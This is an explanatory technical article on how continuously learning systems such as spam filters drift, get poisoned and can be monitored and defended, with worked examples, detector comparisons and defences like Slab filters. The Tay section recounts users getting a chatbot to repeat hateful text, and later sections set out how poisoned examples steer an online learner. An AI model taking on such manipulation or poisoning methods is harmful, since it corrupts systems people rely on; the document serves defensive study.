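# Safeguards and rollback for systems that learn continuously from live data

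## How systems learn from live data and how their updates go wrong

In online learning, a training procedure updates a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, as each new example or small batch of examples arrives. Spam filters, fraud detectors and recommendation systems are typical uses, because the patterns they have to recognise keep changing. These systems are hard to supervise because nobody has inspected the data that will shape the next version, and an error in those data can reach users within minutes. Engineers therefore watch the incoming data, restrict or test updates before they take effect, and save earlier states so they can restore them. Some newer systems rewrite a stored memory or a set of instructions instead of their parameters, which raises much the same problems.

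In most machine learning, engineers collect a dataset, train a model on it and deploy the result. A frozen model keeps the same parameters for as long as it is in use. Under periodic retraining, a new model trained on newer data replaces the old one every week or month, and people have time between updates to examine it. O'Reilly's *Continuous ML*, a chapter for engineers who run machine learning systems, describes continuous learning, in which arriving data trigger the training of an updated model that goes straight into use. The chapter warns that this makes automated verification more important.

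Engineers commonly use "online learning" to cover updates made after each example or in small batches. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, reserve the term for a procedure that updates the model after each example and stores none of them. They classify updating in batches as a kind of incremental learning.

### One message and one update

The simplest rule for such training is online gradient descent:

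θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇ℓ(θ(t), x, y)

Here t counts the updates, and θ(t) is the list of parameters before the current update. The input x is a list of numbers, and y is the correct answer. The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the model's prediction gets further from y. Its gradient, ∇ℓ, lists the rate at which the loss would rise if each parameter increased. Subtracting the gradient therefore moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss on this example. The learning rate η, a small positive number, sets the length of the step.

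A spam filter might handle 1,000,000 messages a day, misjudge 2% of them and update every five minutes. Its method can be very simple. Goodman and Yih (2006), in *Online Discriminative Spam Filter Training*, used gradient descent to train a logistic regression model, which adds up weighted evidence and converts the sum into a probability. Their features were the words in the subject line and headers. On a public test collection of mail, their results would have ranked first on one standard measure and second on another.

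A version with four features can be computed by hand. The first feature is always 1, so its parameter acts as a baseline. The other three are 1 if, respectively, the message contains the word "parcel", the message contains a link, and the sender is in the recipient's address book, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the current parameters are (−1.0, 0.4, 0.2, −2.0). A stranger sends a message containing the word "parcel" and a link, so x = (1, 1, 1, 0). The weighted sum is s = −1.0 + 0.4 + 0.2 = −0.4, and the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns it into a spam probability p of 0.401. Because p is below 0.5, the message goes to the inbox.

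The recipient reports it as spam, which sets y = 1. The usual loss for this model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, and its gradient is (p − y)x, which here equals −0.599 × (1, 1, 1, 0). With η = 0.1, the new parameters are (−0.940, 0.460, 0.260, −2.0). The same message would now get a probability of 0.445 and still reach the inbox. After two more reports of identical messages, the probability would rise to 0.525 and the next copy would go to the junk folder.

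Those three reports also affect mail that nobody reported. The baseline has risen to −0.83 and the weight of "parcel" to 0.57, so a genuine delivery notice that contains the word but no link now scores 0.43 instead of 0.35. The address-book parameter has not changed, because its feature was 0 each time.

In operation, these steps are spread over time. Suppose the message arrives at 09:01. The serving model, the version that answers real requests at that moment, scores it and stores its features. The recipient opens the message and reports it at 09:41. During this 40-minute gap, called the label delay, the filter handles about 28,000 other messages and updates eight times. The system joins the report to the stored features, and the 09:45 update averages the gradient over this example and the others in its batch. The report therefore corrects a model eight versions newer than the one that misclassified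 the message. The update produces a candidate, a version that does not yet serve all users. Once the candidate replaces the serving model, its parameters determine where the next message goes.

### Five causes of a bad update

The system computes an update the same way wherever the pair (x, y) came from. An update can be harmful because the world has changed, a small batch was unrepresentative, the data pipeline has a fault, the model's own outputs shaped the data, or someone tampered with it.

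An update can go wrong even when the live data reflects a real change. During a four-day sale, shops send several times their usual volume of mail, and annoyed users report much of it as spam. A spam filter learns from these reports and raises its weights for words such as "order" and "discount". Those weights work during the sale, but on the Tuesday after it, the filter sends order confirmations to the junk folder.

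Researchers call a change of this kind drift, and define it through probability distributions. Let P(x) be the distribution of inputs, P(y) the share of each class and P(y|x) the probability of each answer given the input. Drift has occurred if the joint distribution P(x, y) differs between two times. Read and Žliobaitė add that the change must be unforeseeable: on their definition a summer that is warmer than the winter is part of the pattern, and a sale held every November arguably is too. The parts of the distribution can change separately or together:

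- Drift in the inputs is a change in P(x). The mail service opens in Portugal and the filter meets far more Portuguese. If the same messages remain spam as before, this is "virtual drift", though the model may still do badly on words it has rarely seen.
- Drift in the class shares is a change in P(y). A large campaign lifts spam from 40% to 60% of all mail. If the typical wording of spam and of good mail stays as it was, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that any given message is spam by 2.25. For a model whose probabilities were accurate before, the parcel message at 0.40 should now stand at 0.60, although not a word of it has changed.
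- Drift in the input–label relation, or "real drift", is a change in P(y|x). Fraudsters copy a courier's delivery notice, and wording that used to mark good mail now mostly marks fraud.

Nobody can observe these distributions directly, so a drift detector has to infer the change from samples. Drift doesn't always raise the error rate, which can stay level or even fall.

**Small batches make updates noisy.** Every five minutes, the filter processes about 3,470 messages and misclassifies about 69. If users correct one mistake in ten, each update rests on about seven corrections. Three of the seven may come from parents who forgot they had subscribed to a school newsletter, and the filter then starts marking school newsletters as spam. A full day supplies 2,000 corrections, which makes the relative sampling error about 17 times smaller.

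The corrections are also unreliable. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, report that labels from user feedback contain more errors than the output of the best filters. If a filter erred on 2% of messages and users, labelling every message, erred independently on 3%, about 60% of the disagreements between them would be the users' mistakes, and disagreements produce the largest gradients.

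**Faults in the data pipeline.** A software release renames a field, and the address-book feature arrives as 0 for every message. Mail from friends loses its credit of −2.0, and some of it lands in junk. Users who find it there mark it as good. Each correction lowers the baseline and the word weights but leaves the address-book weight unchanged, because its feature is now always 0. When engineers repair the field, mail from friends regains its credit, but the baseline and word weights are still too low, so spam from strangers gets through.

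**Feedback loops.** A feedback loop exists when a model's outputs shape its next training data. For example, a noisy batch might lead a spam filter to put a small clinic's appointment reminders in the junk folder. Few patients look there, so hardly anyone corrects the error. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) studies the case where users never check mail marked as spam, and notes that this can cripple classical algorithms that learn from their mistakes. The problem is worse if the pipeline treats uncorrected labels as correct, because every unopened reminder then enters training as another confirmed example of spam, and a chance error can become permanent.

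Read and Žliobaitė class spam filtering among the passive tasks, where predictions have no effect on the later stream. They reserve the term reinforcement learning for systems whose outputs do affect it. The clinic's case does not fit neatly into either category. The reminders keep arriving whatever the filter does, but its decisions determine which of them ever receive a correct label.

In a **poisoning** attack, someone deliberately inserts or alters training data to change what the model learns. For example, a seller of fake watches might open 50 mail accounts, send an advertisement to each and mark every one as "not spam". If honest users submit only seven corrections in the same interval, the seller's 50 make up most of the batch. How much such an attack can change the model depends on the learning rule and on the filters that screen the data before training.

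### The Tay case

The best-known failure of a system said to learn from its users is Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within a day it had posted racist messages and conspiracy theories, and Microsoft took it offline. Before the failure, Microsoft had promised on Tay's official site that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (quoted in Snopes, 2016). The site listed anonymised public data as the bot's primary source, along with material written by staff, including improvisational comedians. Afterwards Microsoft called Tay a machine learning project and said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate".

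Microsoft claimed that Tay learned, but its statements do not describe the mechanism. "Learned" could mean a change in parameters, a growing store of phrases, or a memory of each user's conversation. Many of the worst posts needed none of these. Users typed "repeat after me" and Tay repeated their words, as BuzzFeed News documented in *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*. Fortune (2016) also attributed at least part of the problem to a design that echoed users' statements. BuzzFeed News wrote that Tay's AI absorbed the abuse until the bot produced it unprompted, but cited no technical account for this. The incident is good evidence that hostile users will probe a public system within hours, but weak evidence of poisoned parameters.

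### Whether to update at every step

Read and Žliobaitė nonetheless cite Tay, referencing Wikipedia, as an online algorithm that rapidly assimilated its users' commentary. Their case against constant updating does not depend on this example. First, updating at every step requires the correct label for each example before the next one arrives. They argue that this happens automatically only in forecasting, where tomorrow's temperature, for instance, becomes known tomorrow. In other settings, labels come late, cost money or never come.

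They also argue that the benefit of updating immediately shrinks as examples of a pattern accumulate. A model should use the first example at once because it is all the knowledge there is, but the thousandth adds only a tiny fraction of the total and is less urgent. A model trained offline on a stored batch can use any learning method, and they know of no strictly online algorithm that is more accurate than all the alternatives. The danger of online learning does not shrink, however. A rule that forces an update at every step, whatever the stream contains, exposes the model to attackers and to runaway deterioration. They recommend avoiding online learning where possible, retraining in batches and putting more effort into anomaly alerts.

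Some of the evidence for this is weak. Their survey of practitioners in banking, finance, energy and medicine was informal. They cite Google's spam filter as a system that succeeds without online supervised updates, but acknowledge that they are assuming this and don't know how it works internally. Their strictest objections also don't apply to the spam filter described above, which waits for its labels and trains on batches. The remaining question is whether updating every five minutes instead of every night is worth the risk.

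Frequent updates can help when a pattern is short-lived, an exception that Read and Žliobaitė allow for. But they help only if the labels also arrive before the pattern ends. Suppose a fraud campaign sends 10,000 messages evenly over two hours and then stops. With nightly retraining, all 10,000 get through. If the first reports arrive after 40 minutes and an update five minutes later blocks the rest, only 3,750 get through. But if users need three hours to report the fraud, the frequently updated filter does no better than the nightly one.

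An engineer can also set how often the model updates separately from how much data each update uses. If the filter trains every five minutes on the whole of the past day, the newest interval makes up only 1/288 of the data, so an unusual batch has little effect. This takes more computation and slows the response to the fraud campaign, and a poisoned example stays in the training data for a full day. The schedule also still produces 288 candidates a day, too many for any team to review by hand, so most of the checking has to be automatic.

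## Detecting drift in a live stream

A drift detector is a program that compares recent data with earlier data and raises an alarm when the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Some detectors compare the model's error rates, so they need the correct answers (labels). Others compare the model's inputs or outputs and need no labels.

### Watching the error rate

*Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues, 2004) proposed the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which researchers still use as a baseline. Each time a labelled example arrives, DDM updates p, the model's error rate over the i examples so far, and s, the standard deviation of that rate.

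s = √(p(1 − p)/i)

As long as the data keep the same distribution, a learning model's error rate should fall or level off. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) therefore tracks the error rate p and its standard deviation s, and stores their values when p + s is lowest as p_min and s_min. It issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2·s_min and declares drift at p_min + 3·s_min. A new model then trains only on the examples that arrived since the warning. If the error rate falls back before it reaches the drift level, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

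Suppose the spam filter has made 200 mistakes in 10,000 labelled messages. Then p = 0.02 and s = 0.0014. If p + s is at its lowest so far, the warning level is 0.0228 and the drift level is 0.0242. If the true error rate now doubles to 4%, p + s will on average reach the warning level after about 750 more labelled messages and the drift level after about 1,640. Because p averages over the whole history, a long stable period delays detection. If the same doubling came after 1,000,000 labelled messages, p + s would take about 14,200 more to reach the drift level.

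DDM can also raise a false alarm early on. A filter with a 2% error rate has a 53% chance of getting its first 31 labelled messages right. If it does, p_min and s_min are both 0, so both thresholds are 0 and the next mistake counts as drift. Engineers can avoid this with a longer warm-up period.

Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial datasets in which the correct rule changed at known points. On one of them, a neural network finished with an error rate of 0.2% with DDM and 35.1% without it. A perceptron, a simple linear model, gained little or nothing from DDM on several datasets. DDM raised no alarm on census data from a single point in time, which Gama and colleagues took as evidence that it resists false alarms. That was only one dataset, and later tests suggest that DDM does not resist them well.

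The Page–Hinkley test descends from a method that E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting a continuous process. It adds up small excesses of error until they become too large to ignore. Let e(i) be 1 if the model got example i wrong and 0 if it got it right, and let ē(i) be the average of these values up to that point. The test computes

m(t) = Σ (e(i) − ē(i) − δ), summed over i = 1 to t

where δ is a small allowance for harmless variation. While the error rate is steady, each term is slightly negative on average and m(t) sinks. When mistakes become more frequent, m(t) climbs, and the test raises an alarm once it stands more than λ above its lowest value so far. With δ = 0.005 and λ = 50, the jump from 2% to 4% after 10,000 messages would trigger an alarm about 4,300 messages later. Lowering λ to 20 cuts the wait to about 1,460 but makes false alarms more likely. A rise from 2.0% to 2.4%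 is smaller than the allowance, so the sum would not build up at all, except by chance.

Both methods depend on settings that suit one speed of change better than another. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from Time-Changing Data with Adaptive Windowing*, introduced ADWIN, which adjusts the length of its memory to the data. It keeps a window of recent results and looks for a point at which to cut it into an older part, with n₀ results and mean μ₀, and a newer part, with n₁ results and mean μ₁. It discards the older part if

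|μ₀ − μ₁| ≥ ε_cut, where ε_cut = √((1/2m) · ln(4n/δ)) and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n is the length of the whole window, and δ is now the tolerated probability of a false alarm. The window grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change.

ADWIN has two proven guarantees when results are independent. If the true error rate has been constant throughout the window, the probability that ADWIN cuts the window at any given step is at most δ. If the average true error rate differs between the two parts of the window by more than 2ε_cut, ADWIN shortens the window to the newer part or less with probability at least 1 − δ.

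The guarantee limits false alarms per step, so δ = 0.002 would allow up to 20 in 10,000 steps, although the bound is loose and the real number is usually lower. The threshold ε_cut is also large relative to a low error rate. For two parts of 5,000 results each, it is 0.058, so an error rate of 2% would have to rise to 7.8% to trigger an alarm. Bifet and Gavaldà give a practical version that accounts for the variance of the results, which lowers the threshold to about 0.024 when the two parts have error rates of 2% and 4%. With this version, the doubling after 10,000 labelled messages would trigger an alarm about 4,500 messages later.

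DDM, Page–Hinkley and ADWIN all need the error rate on a fair sample of messages, and user reports don't supply one. If users correct one mistake in ten, the visible error rate of the spam filter is 0.2%. If the mail app then gets a larger "report spam" button and users correct two in ten, the visible rate doubles and the detectors may raise an alarm, although the filter has not changed. Reviewers could instead label 500 randomly chosen messages a day. This would give a fair estimate of the error rate, but collecting the 1,640 messages that DDM needs would take more than three days.

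### Tests that need no labels

A two-sample test estimates how likely a difference between two samples would be if both came from the same distribution. One sample is a reference, such as last month's mail, and the other is recent. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of a single feature. The Population Stability Index (PSI), common in credit scoring, sorts a feature's values into bins and adds up (a − r)·ln(a/r), where r and a are the shares of reference and recent values in each bin. Other methods compare all the features jointly, for example by training a classifier to tell reference messages from recent ones. If the classifier does clearly better than guessing, the two samples differ.

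These tests can also run on a model's outputs. If the filter normally sends 40% of mail to the junk folder, the share in a five-minute interval of 3,470 messages varies by about 0.8 percentage points by chance. A rise to 44% would stand out within one interval, well before most reports arrive. Engineers can also test a neural network's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from an input on the way to an answer. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, note that drift detection for images and video typically works on such learned representations. In a system that keeps updating, outputs and representations also change because the model does, so engineers have to pass the reference and recent samples through the same version of the model before comparing the results.

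Testing many features produces false alarms. If a monitor tests 1,000 features at the 1% level, about ten will raise an alarm even when nothing has changed. If the tests run every five minutes, that makes about 2,880 false alarms a day. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each feature is tested at the 0.001% level. This limits the chance of any false alarm in a five-minute interval to 1%, or about three intervals a day. However, a change in one feature then has to be much larger for the test to detect it.

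With large samples, a test can also flag changes too small to matter. Between two days of 1,000,000 messages each, a rise in the frequency of one word from 5.0% to 5.1% is significant at the 1% level, but it may make no difference to the filter. An engineer therefore has to choose the smallest change that matters as well as a significance level. The time of day matters too, because mail at three in the morning differs from mail at nine, and a reference sample from the wrong hour will trigger alarms on an ordinary day.

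Small samples can cause more false alarms, depending on the measure. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data without any drift. At the usual threshold of 0.2, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150 records, and on no days with 300 or more. The KS test raised an alarm on an average of 0.4 days or fewer. Even a single test at the 5% level should raise more than that by chance, on about 1.5 days, so the result doesn't show that KS tests rarely raise false alarms when a team monitors hundreds of features.

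More seriously, label-free tests can miss a change in the relation between inputs and labels. If exact copies of a courier's notice replace genuine ones, the correct label changes but the distribution of inputs stays the same. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, measured the effect by inserting artificial changes into seven real datasets. They scored detectors from 0 to 1 with F1, which combines the share of alarms that were correct and the share of drifts that the detector found. ABCD(X), which monitors only the inputs, scored 0.98 when features abruptly swapped places and 0.0 when one class of examples abruptly received a different label.

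Error-based detectors can't identify the cause of an alarm, because the error rate can rise under both real and virtual drift. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) separates the two cases by training two classifiers to distinguish old data from recent data, one using only the inputs and the other using both inputs and labels. If the labels make old and recent data easier to tell apart, P(y|x) has changed, which is real drift. If the inputs distinguish them and the labels don't help further, the drift is virtual.

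Distinguishing virtual drift from a change in the input–label relation can avoid unnecessary labeling and retraining. In Oda's experiment on purely virtual drift, always retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by only 0.002. But when old and recent inputs barely overlap, no test can establish whether the relation has changed, because there are hardly any comparable examples. The method then reports that the two periods are incomparable.

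### Label delay

A detector that relies on errors can't react before the labels arrive. In Oda's test, the two-classifier method detected a change in the input–label relation after 1,300 examples when labels arrived immediately, after 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 examples late, and after 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 late. Detection of virtual drift didn't slow down, because it uses only the inputs.

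A fixed delay like this is the simplest case. In practice some users report a message within a minute and others after two days, so labels from before and after a change arrive mixed together. Each method suffers in its own way:

- DDM averages old and new errors and reaches its thresholds later. When it finally declares drift, the examples that arrived since the warning include messages from before the change, and the replacement model trains on them too.
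- Page–Hinkley can slow down more than the mixture suggests. If half the arriving labels describe messages from before a jump from 2% to 4%, the initial excess falls from 2 points to 1. After subtracting the allowance of 0.5, the sum grows at a third of its former speed.
- ADWIN looks for a point that separates old results from new ones. Mixed arrivals blur that point and reduce the difference between the two parts of the window.
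- Two-sample tests on inputs and outputs are unaffected, but engineers still need labels to find out whether the change matters.

The monitor can reorder results by when the filter made each prediction. This removes the mixing, but the system then has to wait until most labels for a period have arrived. Early labels are also a biased sample, because users notice spam in the inbox sooner than good mail in the junk folder. If the monitor counts every unreported message as correctly classified, a new fraud campaign will at first look like good performance.

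### How the detectors compare

Oda compared several detectors on artificial streams of 20,000 examples. The rule that determines the correct answer changed halfway through some streams, only the inputs changed in others, and nothing changed in the rest. The table shows the results at default settings. SEA is a stream in which the threshold separating two classes moves.

| Detector | Runs with a false alarm | Missed drifts | Delay in examples |
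|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 21–660 |
| Page–Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% on SEA | 56–5,320 |
| Classifier on inputs only | 0% | all changes in the input–label relation | 1,000 |
| Oda's method | 0% | 0% | 500–1,650 |

The last row should be read with caution because Oda designed both the method and the test. Zero false alarms in 40 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. The results for the older detectors are more useful. Oda tried to tune them to raise no false alarms on unchanging data. No setting in the range tried achieved this for DDM, and Page–Hinkley did so only at a threshold that missed every SEA drift.

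Results were worse on real data with artificial drifts. Cerqueira and colleagues tuned each of 14 detectors on six datasets and tested it on the seventh. When one class abruptly changed its label, the best detector, SEED, averaged an F1 of 0.37. ADWIN scored 0.16, and DDM and Page–Hinkley each scored 0.09. Another detector, GMA, found all of these changes, but more than nine in ten of its alarms were false. Gradual changes were harder for most detectors. All of these tests assumed that labels arrived immediately.

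Iovine and colleagues tested ten detectors on 16 datasets and found that none was best on every measure. ADWIN was among the fastest and found the most drifts, but it was prone to false alarms. Page–Hinkley and DDM raised fewer false alarms but were slower. The DDM result partly contradicts Oda, who found DDM fast but prone to false alarms. One likely reason is that the detectors monitored different models. In another experiment by Iovine and colleagues, on a single artificial stream, DDM averaged 238,456 examples between false alarms when it monitored a naive Bayes classifier and 1,408 when it monitored a decision tree. In Cerqueira and colleagues' tests on electricity data, Page–Hinkley's F1 score ranged from 0.0 to 0.78 depending on the learning algorithm.

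A published ranking is therefore a poor guide to a particular system. Engineers can replay several quiet weeks from their own logs to count false alarms, then insert artificial changes of known size and measure how long detection takes. The false-alarm count may not hold on new data, since Oda found that some settings that produced no false alarms on one set of unchanging streams produced them on another set from the same source.

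### Drift that the learner hides

Online learning makes the error rate less informative about drift, because a model that adapts quickly can keep its errors low while the world changes a great deal. Suppose the best weight for the word "parcel" rises by 0.01 at every update, and each update closes a tenth of the gap between the filter's weight and the best one. The gap settles at 0.1. After 288 updates, the best weight has risen by 2.88, but the filter has never been more than 0.1 behind. Its error rate barely changes, so DDM, Page–Hinkley and ADWIN don't detect the drift.

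Iovine and colleagues found mixed evidence on this. They compared a decision tree that grows as examples arrive with an adaptive version that also replaces branches that have become inaccurate. On one stream with gradual drift, the share of drifts that DDM missed rose from 40% with the plain tree to 80% with the adaptive one. For ADWIN it rose from 20% to 30%, but for CUSUM, a close relative of Page–Hinkley, it fell from 40% to 30%.

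A frozen reference model can expose the hidden change. Engineers keep a copy of the filter from, say, the start of the month, stop updating it and run it on the same messages as the live filter without using its answers. In the "parcel" example, a copy from the start of the day would be 2.88 behind by the end of it, and its errors would rise. The two error rates have to be read together:

- If the frozen copy gets worse and the live filter doesn't, the stream has changed and the filter is following it. An attacker who imitates gradual drift can produce the same pattern.
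- If the live filter gets worse and the frozen copy doesn't, the updates have probably damaged the filter. This pattern may justify a rollback.
- If both get worse, the mail may have become harder to classify, the change may be too fast for the learner, or the labels or the data pipeline may be faulty.

This comparison needs few labels. When both filters give the same answer to a message, they are both right or both wrong, so only disagreements affect the difference between their error rates. Suppose they disagree on 30 of 2,000 randomly chosen messages. Reviewers read only those 30 and find that the live filter was right on 25 and the frozen copy on 5. The live filter's error rate is then one percentage point lower. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in 10,000.

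User reports can't replace the reviewers here. Users rarely correct mail that the live filter has wrongly put in the junk folder, so their reports may never show that a frozen copy would have been right to deliver it.

A frozen copy also goes out of date. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) tested 128 pairs of model and dataset, combining four standard types of regression model with 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. Each model trained on one year of data and then made predictions at a later date without retraining. The researchers divided its error at that date by its error at the time of training. They found degradation in 91% of the pairs, even though they had chosen datasets without abrupt changes. Some models got worse gradually, and others failed suddenly after a long accurate period.

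Vela and colleagues conclude that data drift can't fully explain this ageing. They point out that some models stayed accurate on drifting data, and that on one dataset a neural network deteriorated after a year while a linear model did not. This shows that the choice of model matters, but it doesn't rule out drift as the cause, because the relation between inputs and labels can change while a chart of the target variable looks steady. Their 91% figure is for how often models got worse, not how much worse, and it comes from regression models rather than spam filters.

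A frozen copy's error normally rises as the copy ages, so a monitor needs a limit for that rise based on past experience. The copy's age also affects what a comparison can detect. If the live filter deteriorates by 0.1 percentage points a day, comparing it with yesterday's copy will show almost no difference, while comparing it with a copy from 30 days ago will show a difference of about 3 points, provided that the older copy has not deteriorated too. Keeping copies of several ages helps detect both sudden damage and slow decline, but each message must then run through several models.

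## How poisoned data steers an online learner, and which filters stop it

An attacker who can add training examples can push an online learner towards parameters of his choice, one update at a time. Suppose the seller of fake watches repeats his 50 false reports in every five-minute interval, alongside the seven honest corrections. His advertisement contains the word "watch" and a link, and the spam filter at first gives it a spam probability of 0.90. If the learning rate is 0.1 and we ignore the honest corrections' effect on the same parameters, the probability drops below 0.5 after 12 updates, or one hour. The baseline parameter falls by 0.76 over that hour, so unrelated spam is also more likely to get through.

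To prevent this, engineers can put a data filter before the training step to decide which examples may change the model. How well the filter works depends on the attacker's goal. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes integrity attacks, which get harmful input accepted, from availability attacks, which get good input blocked. The watch seller's attack is an integrity attack. Either kind can target a single message or damage the model indiscriminately, and a filter that stops indiscriminate damage can miss a targeted attack.

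### What the attacker knows and wants

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) defines two settings by the attacker's goal. A semi-online attacker cares only about the final model, because that is the one people will use. A fully online attacker wants the model to do badly throughout the stream, because people use every version. In this first formulation, both attackers know the whole stream in advance.

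Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, made the fully online attacker more realistic. This attacker knows only the stream so far, can add poisoned examples only at positions fixed beforehand, and tries to maximise the sum of the model's losses on the clean examples. The semi-online attacker still knows the whole clean stream and can insert up to K examples anywhere in it. Both attackers know the learning rule, the learning rate and the data filter, so a defence can't rely on keeping these secret.

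A spam filter that updates every five minutes fits the fully online setting, but a spammer planning one large campaign for Friday evening cares mainly about the model in use then. That is closer to the semi-online case, which Wang and Chaudhuri found easier to attack. In their experiments, on streams of 400 examples, the best attacks on a final model concentrated near the end of the stream if the learning rate was constant or fell slowly. If the rate fell quickly, in proportion to 1/t, the best attacks concentrated at the beginning, and the model was more vulnerable. They suspect that a model is at risk when it depends heavily on a few examples. They suggest serving an average of many recent versions of the model, but did not test this.

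### Why a limit on size fails

The simplest data filter rejects examples that are too large. The size of x is its length ‖x‖, the square root of the sum of its squared features, and the filter accepts an example only if ‖x‖ ≤ R. This stops an attacker from moving the model a long way with one enormous example. Wang and colleagues proved that it does little else. Let θ* be the attacker's target parameters, λ the length of θ*, and ε the distance from the target that the attacker will tolerate. A semi-online attacker succeeds whenever

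K > C · log(λ/ε)

where C depends on the size limit and the learning rate, among other things.

The proof uses the fact that each logistic regression update adds a multiple of x to the parameters. If x points from the current parameters to the target, the model moves straight towards the target. Each such example removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance, so the distance shrinks geometrically. If every poisoned example removes 5% of it, 45 examples cut the distance to a tenth, 90 to a hundredth and 135 to a thousandth. A tighter limit slows this down, because C grows roughly in proportion to 1/R when R is small. Halving R would then raise the number of examples needed for each tenfold reduction from 45 to about 90. It would also reject more honest examples, which slows the correct learning that could undo the damage.

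The theorem allows x to be any list of numbers within the limit, which gives an attacker more freedom than a real spammer has. A message either contains a word or doesn't, so a spammer can't use fractions or negative numbers. This makes it harder to aim an update precisely. The watch seller did not need precision, however, and his short advertisement would pass any reasonable size limit.

### Checking the label

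The seller's attack relied on false labels. Under a labelling oracle, the attacker can submit examples, but a trusted person or program labels them. A reviewer would label the watch advertisement as spam, and training on it would strengthen the filter.

Whether an oracle stops an attack in general depends on geometry. Training on x with the label "spam" changes a logistic model in exactly the same way as training on −x with the label "not spam". Wang and colleagues therefore rewrite every permitted example as a spam example, which turns the data filter into a set of permitted directions for the update. They then distinguish these cases:

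- If the set contains a short line from zero towards the target, the attacker can reach the target as fast as under a size limit.
- If the set lies inside a convex region that contains no point in the direction of the target, no number of poisoned examples will reach it. Every update adds a positive multiple of a permitted point, and such a sum can't leave the range of directions that the region covers.
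- If the set contains points in the direction of the target but excludes those near zero, the attack can be fast, slow or impossible.

A one-parameter example shows how wide the last range is. The model starts at 0.5, the attacker's target is 1 and the learning rate is 1. An attacker who can freely choose the size of the input x needs one example. If the size must be 10, the attacker needs at least 8 examples, and if it must be 20, at least 551, because the model is already confident about such large inputs and their gradients are tiny. If the size must be 2.5, the first update overshoots to 1.058 and the model can never return to 1.

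The impossibility result covers only one target model and doesn't rule out an attack that produces a different harmful one. An oracle also doesn't stop attacks that use correct labels. Wang and colleagues did not test the oracle because they had no suitable labelling functions for their datasets. In the running example, user reports are not an oracle, because the attacker owns some of the accounts that file them.

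### Centroid and Slab filters

Two further data filters compare each example with typical examples of its class. Let μ₊ be the average of the clean spam examples (the centroid of that class) and μ₋ the average of the clean good ones. The distance-to-centroid filter accepts an example with label y if

‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ τ

where τ is a threshold that the engineer chooses. The Slab filter measures the difference only along the line that joins the two centroids:

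|(μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ_y)| ≤ τ

Here the dot means multiplying the two lists feature by feature and adding the products. Both filters also keep the size limit R.

The centroid filter accepts examples inside a ball of radius τ around each centroid. If τ is larger than the distance from zero to the nearer centroid, one ball contains zero and small examples that point in every direction, so the attack is as fast as before. Let v = θ* − θ(0) be the change the attacker wants. No attack reaches the target if μ₊ · v < 0, μ₋ · v > 0, and τ is no larger than the length of either centroid's projection on v. Every accepted example then moves the model away from the target or perpendicular to v.

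For Slab, let d = μ₊ − μ₋. The attack is fast if τ exceeds |d · μ₊| or |d · μ₋|, because the accepted region again contains zero. No attack reaches the target if τ ≤ d · μ₊, τ ≤ −d · μ₋ and d · v < 0. The last condition means the attacker wants to move the model against the difference between the classes, for example to make it confuse spam with good mail.

In a two-feature example, the first feature counts money words relative to the average message, and the second counts mentions of a company called Acme in the same way. Let μ₊ = (2, 0) and μ₋ = (−2, 0), so d = (4, 0), and let τ = 6. A watch advertisement at (2, 0) labeled "not spam" scores 4 × (2 + 2) = 16, which is above τ, so Slab rejects it. Slab accepts spam examples with a first feature between 0.5 and 3.5, and good ones between −3.5 and −0.5. Training on either kind raises the weight for money words, so no sequence of accepted examples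 can lower it. With τ = 9, Slab would also accept spam examples with a first feature slightly below zero, and training on those could lower the weight.

Slab places no limit on the second feature beyond the limit on overall size. A competitor can still teach the spam filter to treat Acme's name as a sign of spam by sending real spam that mentions Acme. Wang and colleagues leave attacks on particular inputs to future work.

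### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested the size, centroid and Slab filters on four datasets. In the semi-online tests, the attacker added poisoned examples after the clean stream and aimed for the exact reverse of the model that clean data would have produced.

| Dataset | Features | Clean examples used to build the filter | Clean stream | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
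| Breast Cancer | 9 | 100 | 400 | 80 |
| IMDB film reviews | 100 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 200 |
| MNIST, handwritten 1 or 7 | 784 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST, bag or sandal | 784 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 100 |

The size limit was the weakest filter and Slab was the strongest. Slab could block the attack while letting 70–80% of the clean examples reach the learner. The boundaries between fast and impossible attacks did not always match the theory, because a strict threshold also raises C and the attacker had a fixed number of examples. With a higher learning rate, attacks succeeded in more of the range where the theory predicted success, but still failed where it predicted failure.

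In the fully online tests, the attacker poisoned one example in ten. The slab filter again did best on every dataset. The centroid filter beat the size limit on three datasets but not on the film reviews, where a weak filter could let the attacker cause more errors than there were poisoned examples. Error rates were mostly lowest when the threshold kept 70% or 90% of the clean data. A stricter filter removed too much of the clean data the model needed to recover from the poisoning.

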